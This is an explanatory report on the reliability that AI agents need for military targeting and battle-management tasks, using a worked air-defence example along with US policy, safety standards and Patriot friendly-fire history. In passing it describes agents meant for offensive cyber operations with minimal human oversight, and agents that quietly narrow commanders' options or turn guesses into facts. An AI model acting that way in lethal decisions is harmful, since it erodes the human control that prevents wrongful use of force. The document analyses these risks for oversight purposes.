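# How reliable AI agents must be to carry out multi-step military tasks

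## AI agents, the kill chain and battle management

An AI agent is a computer system built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The model plans a task, calls other software to do parts of it, reads the results and continues until its own output marks the goal as met. Armed forces are buying agents to connect the steps between detecting a possible target and acting on it, and to help staffs run a battle. Both jobs consist of many small steps that depend on one another, so an early mistake can reach the end of the sequence unnoticed. A defence organisation considering buying an agent has to decide how often the whole sequence must be completed correctly, and what evidence it would accept that the agent meets that standard.

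### The kill chain

The kill chain is the military term for the sequence of steps a force takes to find and attack a target. US joint doctrine on targeting lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The doctrine applies them mainly to targets that turn up too late for the ordinary planning cycle. These targets leave the least time to act, and the case for automation is easiest to make for them.

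Finding means that a sensor or a person detects a possible target. Fixing means establishing what it is and where it is. Crews then track it to keep its position current and avoid confusing it with other objects nearby. The fourth step, which doctrine calls "target", is the decision. Staff check the law, the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when a force may shoot) and the whereabouts of civilians and friendly forces, weigh the options, and seek approval from whoever has the authority. Engaging means carrying out the approved action. Analysts then assess what happened and whether the commander needs to do more.

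The steps of the kill chain do not always run in order. If a crew loses a track, the staff go back to finding it. Much of what a force finds turns out to be something like an airliner or a friendly patrol and is never engaged, so a large part of the work is ruling things out.

### Battle management

Battle management is the wider job of directing forces during operations, which involves keeping the picture of the battlefield current, matching units to tasks and avoiding conflicts between them. In US doctrine, battle managers work within orders and guidance that a proper authority has already given. Their work is part of command and control. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard US definition of that term: the authority and direction that a designated commander exercises over assigned forces to accomplish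 a mission. Most of battle management is control, which the paper distinguishes from command. Command sets the intent and the starting conditions, and control adjusts those conditions as the situation changes.

Richard and colleagues describe five imagined settings where agents might fit, which together give a fair account of what a staff does. One agent maintains a shared picture of the sea and air around a group of warships and carries it over from one watch to the next. Another drafts plans over a long cycle and revises them when the weather or the enemy's position changes. Of the other three, one coordinates several levels of headquarters, one combines the work of allied nations that have different rules of engagement, and one tracks which units are free and proposes new tasks for them. The measures for this work include the accuracy of the picture, the quality and timing of decisions,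 and whether operators rely on the system about as much as its performance justifies.

### How an agent works

The language model at the centre of an agent takes in text, and often images, and produces more text. The rest of the agent is software around the model. A control loop, called the orchestrator, gives the model the goal, a list of tools it may call and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs a next step, such as a query to a radar database. The orchestrator runs the query, adds the result to the record and passes the whole record back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or a request for human help, or until the loop reaches a limit the designers set.

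Besides that running record, an agent may keep notes that outlast the session, so an operator who comes on shift inherits whatever the system stored under the previous operator. An agent may also act as an orchestrator, delegating part of the task to another agent, usually in ordinary sentences, and receiving the answer as input.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives an example of how an agent can combine differing sensor readings. A radar reports a vehicle moving at 45 miles per hour, and a camera reports one at 38. An agent that knows from the context that it is following trucks across open country can treat the two readings as one vehicle, seen with different delays and from different angles. Older software needs a hand-written rule for each pair of sensors to do the same. But if there were really two trucks, the agent would have removed one of them from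 the picture.

An invented case will make the sequence concrete. An agent sits in an air-defence cell, the small team that watches a stretch of sky. When a report of an unknown aircraft arrives, the agent

1. reads the report and opens a case;
2. finds the matching radar track;
3. checks whether the aircraft answers electronic identification signals;
4. compares the track with filed flight plans;
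5. queries a second sensor;
6. merges the readings into one position, height and speed;
7. lists friendly and civil aircraft nearby;
8. retrieves the rules of engagement in force;
9. sets out courses of action, meaning separate options for what the force should do, such as continuing to watch, calling the aircraft by radio or sending a fighter to look;
10. drafts a recommendation, with its evidence, for the duty officer.

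The first six steps belong to finding, fixing and tracking, and the last four prepare the decision. In this example, a person reads the draft and decides, and the agent never engages anything.

An image classifier, the older kind of military AI, receives one picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Somebody else chooses the picture, and a tester can run ten thousand labelled pictures through the classifier and count the mistakes. A chatbot that answers once can give a much wider range of answers, but there is still only one to check, and a person reads it before it has any effect. An agent's output at each step shapes the next step, and the agent itself selects which sources to query. Richard and colleagues therefore argue that testing should cover the whole path, which they call a trajectory, including the tool calls and hand-offs. Variation builds up along that path, so two runs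 from an identical report may query different sensors and end in different recommendations.

Davidovic contrasts AI agents with older command software, using the example of Lattice, a product of the US company Anduril that merges feeds from many sensors into one display. She finds no public evidence that a language model runs it. In older systems, engineers had to specify in advance what warrants an alert, such as an object crossing a perimeter. A commander could not say halfway through an operation that a hostage might be in one of the trucks and ask which one. A language-model agent can take that request in plain speech and search the camera feeds for a scrap of matching clothing. But Davidovic argues that the same initiative and freedom of interpretation leave human judgement without substance in the parts of the kill chain where agents work.

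### What the United States is buying

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, issued an artificial intelligence strategy as a six-page memorandum to its senior leaders. Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single accountable leader, along with short deployment deadlines and a board that can waive some requirements. Two of the projects concern agents. Enterprise Agents is for office work, while Agent Network is for developing and testing agents that help staffs manage battles and advise commanders, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic notes that within days the Defense Innovation Unit, which connects the Pentagon with commercial technology firms, offered a 100-million-dollar prize for software that lets commanders direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

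Agent Network launched on 25 June 2026, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. The fullest official account is the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the project with the regional commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The project builds on software from two contractors, Palantir, whose command-and-control software underlies the Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, a younger firm that makes software for coordinating agents. According to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, a Pentagon official put Maven's users at over 100,000 in September.

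The Department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. It also promises rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight throughout development and fielding, but the release contains neither a required success rate nor an error rate that would stop the project.

This description covers finding, fixing and tracking from the six steps, along with drafting options, and it leaves approval and engagement to people. That is narrower than January's "kill chain execution". The CDAO has described a phased approach that starts with a common framework for agents and puts "initial targeting agents" into use within the first year. These statements are compatible, because an agent may do much of the targeting work without making the final decision. Schogol (2026) reports in *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,'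 not control it* that David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. That distinction is good for policy but harder to locate in a working system. An agent that scans thousands of reports and presents three options has also set aside everything else, and the commander cannot approve an option the agent left out. Richard and colleagues use command theory to make the same point, arguing that whoever chooses the sources to query holds a share of the decision, even if no order assigned it.

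Most news since the launch has been about renaming. On 13 November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, following a September executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. The Department told contractors that existing programmes and partnerships would continue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, said it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) lists Maven among the programmes the office supports but does not report any progress on Agent Network. By late November outside experts were urging the Pentagon to publish more about the renamed office, as its predecessor had done, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after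 Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

Other American projects divide the work between people and agents differently. Army Cyber Command, which defends and attacks computer networks, has been building a workforce of AI agents since April. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that a human checks all of the agents' work for now and that the command gives them more freedom gradually as they prove reliable. But the same command sponsors a project for offensive cyber agents whose public description says the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). Nobody outside the programme knows whether a working tool exists. A reference to a "human in the loop" in one announcement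 may therefore not reflect the policy of a whole department, or even of one command.

Outside the United States, the closest public counterpart is probably Britain's Digital Targeting Web. The Ministry of Defence announced it in 2025 to connect sensors and weapons across the services and speed up targeting decisions, with more than £1 billion in funding and a target date of 2027. The match is loose because the ministry described a network with AI as one component, while the Pentagon describes a set of agents.

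### Four things that "reliable" can mean

When a supplier calls an agent 95% reliable, the figure could refer to at least four different quantities.

The most common measure is accuracy on individual questions. Evaluators give the model a set of separate questions, such as which type of aircraft a photograph shows, and count the correct answers. Each question is complete and clearly stated, and an error on one does not affect the next.

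Step reliability is the probability that an agent does one step correctly under stated conditions. In the air-defence cell, step four, the comparison with flight plans, may almost never go wrong on a quiet morning with complete data. It may fail often when there is a delayed departure, a mistyped call sign and forty other aircraft on the screen. A step reliability figure is close to meaningless without its conditions, and high accuracy on tidy questions is weak evidence of how an agent will perform in crowded airspace.

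Task reliability is the probability that the whole sequence is correct, again under stated conditions. If all ten steps must be right, task reliability cannot exceed the reliability of the least reliable step, and is usually lower. An agent can sometimes correct its own mistakes, as when the second sensor at step five exposes a wrong match at step four. It can also reach a correct recommendation by luck after a wrong identification, and a tester who looks only at the final draft will count that run as a success.

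Hazardous failure is an error that could lead to wrongful or unintended use of force. It differs from a task left unfinished, and the difference matters a great deal in a cell that can call on weapons:

| What happens | Task correct? | Hazardous failure? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recognises a delayed airliner and recommends continued watching | Yes | No |
| The second sensor does not respond, so the agent stops and hands the case to the duty officer | No | No |
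| The agent misses the airliner's flight plan, labels it hostile and recommends preparing to engage | No | Yes |
| The agent labels an attacking aircraft as an airliner and recommends no action | No | No |

The last case shows the limits of the definition. A missed attacker can lead to deaths, but the harm comes from a failure to use force, so it has to be counted under task reliability. Handing a case to a person also has drawbacks, because the duty officer may have only two minutes left and a half-finished file. An agent that handed over every case would never cause a hazard, but it would be useless. A buyer therefore needs to know both how often the agent finishes the task correctly and how often it fails in a way that could bring about wrongful force. A task reliability of 90% doesn't distinguish an agent that stops and calls for a person in the other 10% of cases from one that recommends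 an attack on the wrong aircraft in those cases.

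## What military rules demand and where they give no number

No published American or British rule appears to set a numerical limit on how often an AI agent may fail. The rules specify which kinds of failure a developer must guard against and who must sign off on the remaining risk. Some of them do not cover software that makes recommendations but does not fire weapons.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which binds the armed services and the rest of the department. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets an operator has selected.

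Both kinds must go through realistic testing. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the system will work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so a supplier who tests only on data that no adversary has manipulated has not met the requirement. The system must keep its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

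The glossary defines failure broadly, to include human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield as well as faulty software. If an enemy sends a false identification signal and the air-defence agent mislabels the aircraft, the system has failed, even if its code ran as written. But minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so a weapon need not reach the lowest possible risk by never engaging anything. The directive doesn't define "acceptable". It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so its drafters evidently expected somebody to set numbers, but the directive gives none.

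Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording doesn't require a person to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in department policy, and the revised directive does not add it. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive that review if there is an urgent military need.

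After the first round of operational testing, the service that owns the system has to test each further change and confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. This may be the hardest requirement in the directive to meet for an agent whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. No revised version appears to be public, so a buyer should confirm which text is in force before relying on the 2023 wording. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting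 recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems".

### An agent that recommends but does not fire

The 2023 directive may not cover the software Gallego asks about. It excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and an assistant that drafts text for a duty officer seems to be one. Yet the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapon systems that use autonomy to track and identify potential targets, cue them to operators or prioritise selected targets, provided an operator keeps the decision. Much of the air-defence agent's work fits that definition.

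Whether the directive covers an agent therefore depends on what system the agent is part of. If the service buys it as part of a missile battery's fire-control system, the directive's testing rules apply, though not the senior review. If a headquarters buys the same agent as a software subscription and its drafts reach the duty officer on an ordinary screen, the directive probably doesn't apply. The officer reads the same recommendation in both cases, and a mistake in it could bring down an airliner in either. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment and people needed to use them, which leaves unclear whether a planning tool counts as related equipment.

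*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a broader lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means and favours updating the definitions over replacing them. The boundary may also shift in practice. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine but did not release it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Doctrine guides how forces operate and sets no performance standard. But under such doctrine, an agent bought as an adviser could later take on more of the work, which would reopen the question of whether the directive covers it. A buyer can avoid that dispute by writing the directive's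 testing requirements into the contract whether or not they apply.

### How MIL-STD-882E grades a hazard

For system safety, the directive refers developers to Military Standard 882E, which the Pentagon issued in 2012. The standard covers mishaps, which are events that cause unintended death, injury or damage. Engineers begin by listing hazards. One hazard in the air-defence cell is that the agent could label a delayed airliner hostile and the duty officer could accept the label.

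They then grade the severity of the worst credible result as catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible. A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill even one person or cause a loss of $10 million or more, so the airliner case falls in that category.

The standard then describes probability, mainly in words. "Remote", for instance, means unlikely but possible during the life of an item. An appendix gives example figures, which a programme may replace with its own. Severity and probability together give a risk level, which determines which official may accept the risk on the department's behalf. The grades for a hazard that could kill someone are as follows.

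| Probability level | Example figure | Risk level | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | The service's top acquisition official |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | The service's top acquisition official |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | The service's top acquisition official |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
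| Improbable | Below 1 in a million | Medium | The programme manager |

A representative of the future users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

How reliable the agent must be on each report depends on whether a limit applies to a single report or to the agent's whole service life. Suppose the agent will handle 10,000 reports during its service life, and its owners want the chance of even one wrongful shoot-down over that life to stay below 1 in 1,000, the upper edge of "remote". The chance per report then has to stay below about one in ten million, which is far lower than any practical number of test runs could confirm.

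The standard recognises a version of this problem. Its authors accepted that the failure probability of a single software function is difficult to determine and cannot come from historical data. For software, engineers therefore combine severity with the degree of control the software has, in five categories:

1. The software controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can step in to prevent a mishap.
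2. It controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards to act, or it displays information on which an operator must act immediately.
3. It issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or it informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards in place.
4. It gives operators safety-related information, but they do not have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
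5. It has no bearing on safety.

A supplier could argue that an agent which only drafts recommendations belongs in category 4, but category 2 seems to fit better if the duty officer has two minutes and no other source of information. For a potentially fatal hazard in category 4, engineers must analyse the requirements and the architecture and run in-depth safety tests. In category 2 they must also analyse the detailed design and the code. They can do this for the orchestrator, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numerical values that no reviewer can check line by line. If a programme leaves the category 2 work unfinished on a potentially fatal hazard, the standard classes the software's contribution as a high risk. Someone senior must then either pay for the missing analysis or formally accept the risk.

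### British policy and the duty of precaution

The closest British counterpart to Directive 3000.09 is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in 2024. Its first part is a directive that staff must follow. It is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it applies to AI across the ministry's work, including agents that only make recommendations, whether or not they are called weapons. Each main part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical and legal risks, show that the system performs as required in its intended setting, and keep monitoring it in service. Reliability is one of the five ethical principles behind the policy, but the ministry sets no pass mark that applies to every system and leaves each project to define and justify its own.

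The law of armed conflict applies in both countries, and no official can waive it. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States has not ratified it, but the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* also requires feasible precautions. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account.

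This duty can't be stated as a percentage, because what is feasible depends on the situation. A duty officer with ten minutes and a working second radar can check it, but may not be able to when a missile is thirty seconds away. The duty applies to each attack, so a supplier's figure of 99% does not excuse a commander who skipped an easy check on the aircraft in question. The law does not forbid fallible tools, and human observers make mistakes too. Agents might even increase the checks the law requires, because comparing a track with every filed flight plan becomes practicable once software can do it in seconds. The people who plan and decide the attack still hold the duty, and their review of an agent's work may miss its errors.

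### Numbers from other fields

The newest American rules also define reliability without giving a number for it. In its June memorandum, the White House defined it as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" and called for standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days, a period that ended on 3 October. Officials must review the methods before they are published, which will happen only "where appropriate", so outside buyers may never see them. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, another rule, in force since 8 September, requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The article mentions no failure rate.

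Regulators and defence departments have set numbers for other dangerous systems. In the best-known example, from civil aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration's Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B (2024) sets a limit for large airliners of about one in a billion per flight hour on the average probability of each catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many of those on board. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's matching guidance, regulators derived this limit from the historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems, or about one per ten million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided that allowance equally among them, which gives about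 one in a billion for each.

Nuclear weapons have a limit of the same size in a different unit. In 1968 Carl Walske, chair of the committee linking the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, set the limits on accidental nuclear detonation that American designers still use. In normal conditions, the probability must not exceed one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash, it must not exceed one in a million per accident.

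The limit on cluster munitions was much looser. A policy that Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed in 2008 required US forces, from the end of 2018, to use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded after arming. In November 2017, with replacements not ready, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan cancelled that requirement. The 1% limit remains only as one of the ways a new munition can qualify for purchase. Testers can measure the failure rate by firing submunitions and counting the duds, but even this rate proved hard to establish. The Congressional Research Service has reported that manufacturers claimed failure rates of 2% to 5%, while clearance teams often found 10% to 30%.

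A buyer could not sensibly apply any of these limits directly to an agent, because they are set per flight hour, per weapon lifetime or accident, and per submunition, while an agent works case by case. A cell may handle no cases in a quiet hour and fifty in an hour under attack. The aviation figure also depends on parts with known failure rates and backups that fail independently, which lets engineers multiply small probabilities together. It does not cover software mistakes, which aircraft developers address through increasingly strict design and checking processes, as under Military Standard 882E, without claiming a failure rate for the code.

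Unlike an airliner's hydraulic pump, an agent also faces an enemy trying to make it fail. The enemy can learn which reports mislead the agent and send more of them, so the agent's error rate depends partly on what the enemy does. Aircraft and warhead designs change slowly, under formal control, whereas a supplier can replace a language model in an afternoon.

The aviation rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. This requirement may transfer to AI agents better than the number does. A buyer could demand that no single wrong step by the agent be enough to produce a recommendation to engage, and testers could check this by deliberately inserting errors.

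### The 30-day target and the waiver board

The Pentagon's January strategy sets a deadline for new models, not a required level of reliability. Kane and Chaudhry, writing in the defence journal War on the Rocks in August 2026, say it requires adoption of frontier models, the most capable on the market, within 30 days of release. The strategy's Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements in testing, contracting and hiring, but not acts of Congress or the law of armed conflict. Directive 3000.09 and the safety standard are department policy, so on paper the board might set aside parts of either, though Kane and Chaudhry do not report that it has.

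The administration argues for speed on the grounds that delay is harmful. In his June memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption while competitors fielded their own military AI. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), refers to "surging demand" and promises systems that are robust and controllable as well as quickly delivered.

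Hegseth made the argument in more practical terms in a memo on counter-drone weapons that he signed on 28 September. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon. Approvers are to issue interim or time-limited approvals where tests point to low or manageable risk. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version in November. The risk of delay is serious because a unit under drone attack without a working defence can lose people while it waits for approval.

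Kane and Chaudhry agree that the removal of many barriers is long overdue. They note that a single authorisation to run software on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while models change every few weeks. But they object that the Pentagon lacks the people and equipment to evaluate models at that pace. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation roughly in half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Directive 3000.09 relies on this office to judge whether the weapon systems it oversees have met their testing standards. The unit that handles responsible AI has also lost staff. The department therefore relies on vendors' benchmarks, Kane and Chaudhry write, and it missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

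They overstate one point by attributing a one-month deployment mandate to the June memorandum as well. It gives agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures for "rapid onboarding" and sets no deadline for individual models. Their main argument does not depend on this, and the department does not really answer it. Hegseth's counter-drone memo allows interim approval when testing has shown low or manageable risk, so someone must already have done the testing. His ban on repeat reviews suits an interceptor that stays the same from month to month, but a new language model inside an agent is almost by definition a material change, even if the product's name and interface stay the same. For the 30-day target to be compatible with the directive's rule on retesting, the tests must be ready before the model is released and must be run within the month.

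### What Congress has required

The latest defence authorisation act in force, for fiscal year 2026, became law in December 2025. Section 1533 orders the Pentagon to form a team to assess AI models and to produce a department-wide assessment framework, including performance standards, by June 2027. An official reliability number is most likely to appear in that framework, though Congress did not prescribe one. The act also requires the department to notify Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09.

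The bill for fiscal year 2027 remains unfinished. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, and a Senate vote to open debate failed the same month, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate committee's version contains rules on AI and autonomous weapons. Only that version would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Such a command might test new models faster, but it would also judge equipment it wants to field. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described congressional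 support for the command as shaky. If Congress does not pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions lapse and the new Democratic majorities will have to start again.

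## Setting a target for the whole task and for each step

Without an official target, a buyer has to work one out from the job the agent will do. Suppose the agent in the air-defence cell receives 500 tracks a day (a track is the running record of one object on radar) and drafts a recommendation for each. A tester needs each step to end in a result that somebody can mark right or wrong, so it helps to divide the work by result rather than by tool call. This still gives ten steps, though some start or end at different points.

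### Ranking the errors

Errors at most of these steps could contribute to a death, so the severity categories in Military Standard 882E do little to distinguish the steps. It also matters whether staff can undo an error and how long anybody has to notice it. One plausible ranking by all three criteria follows.

| Step | Most worrying error | Can staff undo it? | Time left to notice | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
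| 1. Take in the report | The agent copies a wrong position | Yes, by rereading the report | Nine steps | Low |
| 2. Query sensors | A sensor gives no answer and the agent records "nothing there" | Yes, by asking again | Eight steps | Medium |
| 3. Match tracks | The agent attaches the report to another aircraft's track | Yes, but they must redo every later check | Seven steps | High |
| 4. Check flight plans and friend-or-foe replies | The agent misses an airliner's flight plan | Yes, by repeating the check | Six steps | High |
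| 5. Check protected status and rules of engagement | The agent overlooks a medical aircraft | Yes, until the officer acts | Five steps | High |
| 6. Propose an identity | The agent labels an airliner hostile | Yes, until the officer acts | Four steps | Highest |
| 7. List options | The agent leaves out a radio call | Yes, the officer can add it | Three steps | Medium |
| 8. Check availability and airspace conflicts | The agent misses a friendly aircraft nearby | Only before a launch | Two steps | High |
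| 9. Draft the recommendation | The draft presents a guess as a fact | Yes, until the officer acts | The officer's reading time | Highest |
| 10. Update the picture | A wrong label reaches other units | Often not, because others may have acted on it | None within the task | Highest |

Misidentifying a target can make a wrongful attack look permissible. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence at anything with that label.

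At step four, one kind of error is more dangerous than the other. A friend-or-foe reply is the coded radio answer an aircraft gives to an electronic query. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) describes a long-standing practice in which an aircraft must prove itself friendly, and operators will almost certainly treat one that fails to do so as hostile. Losing a valid reply therefore makes engagement of an innocent aircraft more likely. Accepting a false reply lets an attacker through, which counts as a task failure.

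The wording of the draft can also be dangerous. After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing. According to Hawley, radar interference then produced a false missile track, and a tactical director, meaning only to prepare, told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F-18. An agent's draft that recommends getting ready could have the same effect, so step eight should include the launchers' mode.

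The last step affects later tasks. Richard and colleagues describe a naval agent that passes its inferences and observations to the next watch without distinguishing between them. If the air-defence agent did this, a guess about one aircraft could become evidence about the next. The cell could easily reduce the danger by marking each label as proposed and holding back the update until the duty officer has confirmed it.

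### One target for finishing and one for hazards

The first target is the share of tracks on which the agent must complete all ten steps correctly and early enough for the duty officer to use the draft. The second limits hazardous failures.

Staff workload is a sensible basis for the finishing target. At 99%, five tracks a day come out wrong, late or unfinished. At 90%, fifty do, or about one every half hour. Staff can see the cases the agent hands over but not the errors it doesn't flag, so the target should have a separate figure for each. Systems with similar accuracy can also create very different workloads. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a test called READY in which the accuracy of two systems working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To bring both up to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6%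 of the other's.

The buyer should also set the finishing target separately for different kinds of aircraft. If one track in 500 is an attacker, an agent that always recommends continuing to watch is right 99.8% of the time and never makes a hazardous recommendation. A tester who graded only the final drafts would pass it on both targets, even though it would miss every attack.

The target for hazardous failures depends on how many the responsible authority will accept. Suppose it will accept one hazardous recommendation in 30 days. At 500 tracks a day, the agent handles 15,000 in that time, so it may make at most one hazardous recommendation per 15,000 tasks. Splitting that allowance equally among the ten steps gives each step at most one hazardous error per 150,000 tasks.

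The allowance can be split among the steps because the chance that at least one step causes a hazard cannot exceed the sum of the steps' separate chances, however strongly the steps affect one another. But the split assumes that every hazard begins in one of the steps, and Richard and colleagues describe plans whose parts are each valid alone but contradict one another when combined. A careful buyer would reserve part of the allowance for such cases.

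An equal split is only a starting point, because some steps are much harder to get right than others. If proposing an identity takes half of the total allowance, its limit becomes 1 in 30,000, and the other nine steps get 1 in 270,000 each. That step gets a larger share because it may be impossible to build an agent that meets the stricter limit there, not because the step is less important. A plain database lookup might meet the stricter limit easily.

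"One in 30 days" is also an average. At exactly that rate, and if hazardous recommendations occur independently, the chance of at least one in a given month is 63%, and the cell should expect about 12 a year. For a 90% chance of having none in a month, an authority needs a limit of about 1 in 142,000 tasks, nearly ten times stricter. If a crisis brings 2,000 tracks a day, the same agent will produce about four hazardous recommendations in 30 days, even though its error rate hasn't changed.

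We can't establish by arithmetic alone that one hazardous recommendation a month is acceptable. Richard and colleagues leave that judgment to the authority that decides whether to field the system, since it must also weigh operational need, cost and schedule. The authority might set a looser limit because the duty officer may reject a hazardous recommendation before it leads to a shoot-down, but it should do so only with evidence of how often officers in that cell reject bad drafts.

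### Requiring the agent to match the present staff

The authority could avoid choosing a tolerance by requiring the agent to do at least as well as the people who do the job now. The force already accepts the risk of its present staff, and refusing an agent that makes fewer dangerous mistakes would leave more people at risk. But this standard would be hard to apply, because few forces seem to know how often their staff make such mistakes.

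For example, Hawley counts two friendly-fire losses among 11 Patriot engagements in 2003, or 18%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The figure can't be compared with 1 in 15,000 tasks because it is per engagement, and a cell that watches 500 tracks a day may engage none of them. It isn't really a human error rate either, because the crews were supervising a highly automated system and, Hawley says, did what the Army had trained them to do.

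Laboratory studies can count how many chances for error people had, but the work is less realistic. *Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment in which people who only had to watch a simulated airspace missed about 13% of critical changes, such as the appearance of a new aircraft. In the paper's own study, 51 students aboard a simulated frigate also had to classify aircraft by threat and assign missiles. A table that logged every change made these students more likely to miss changes, although it had helped people who were only watching. A cell's error rate may therefore change whenever it adopts a new tool, including an agent.

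Safety engineers in nuclear and chemical plants commonly start from an error rate of about 2% for a routine, well-practised task done quickly and about 16% for a complex task that demands much skill and understanding. They then adjust these rates for time pressure, poor displays and other conditions. If all ten of the cell's steps were routine and nobody corrected mistakes, a staff with a 2% error rate on each step would get about 82% of tracks entirely right. These are planning figures from other industries, but they suggest that human staff would not come close to 99.9% reliability on every step without checking one another's work.

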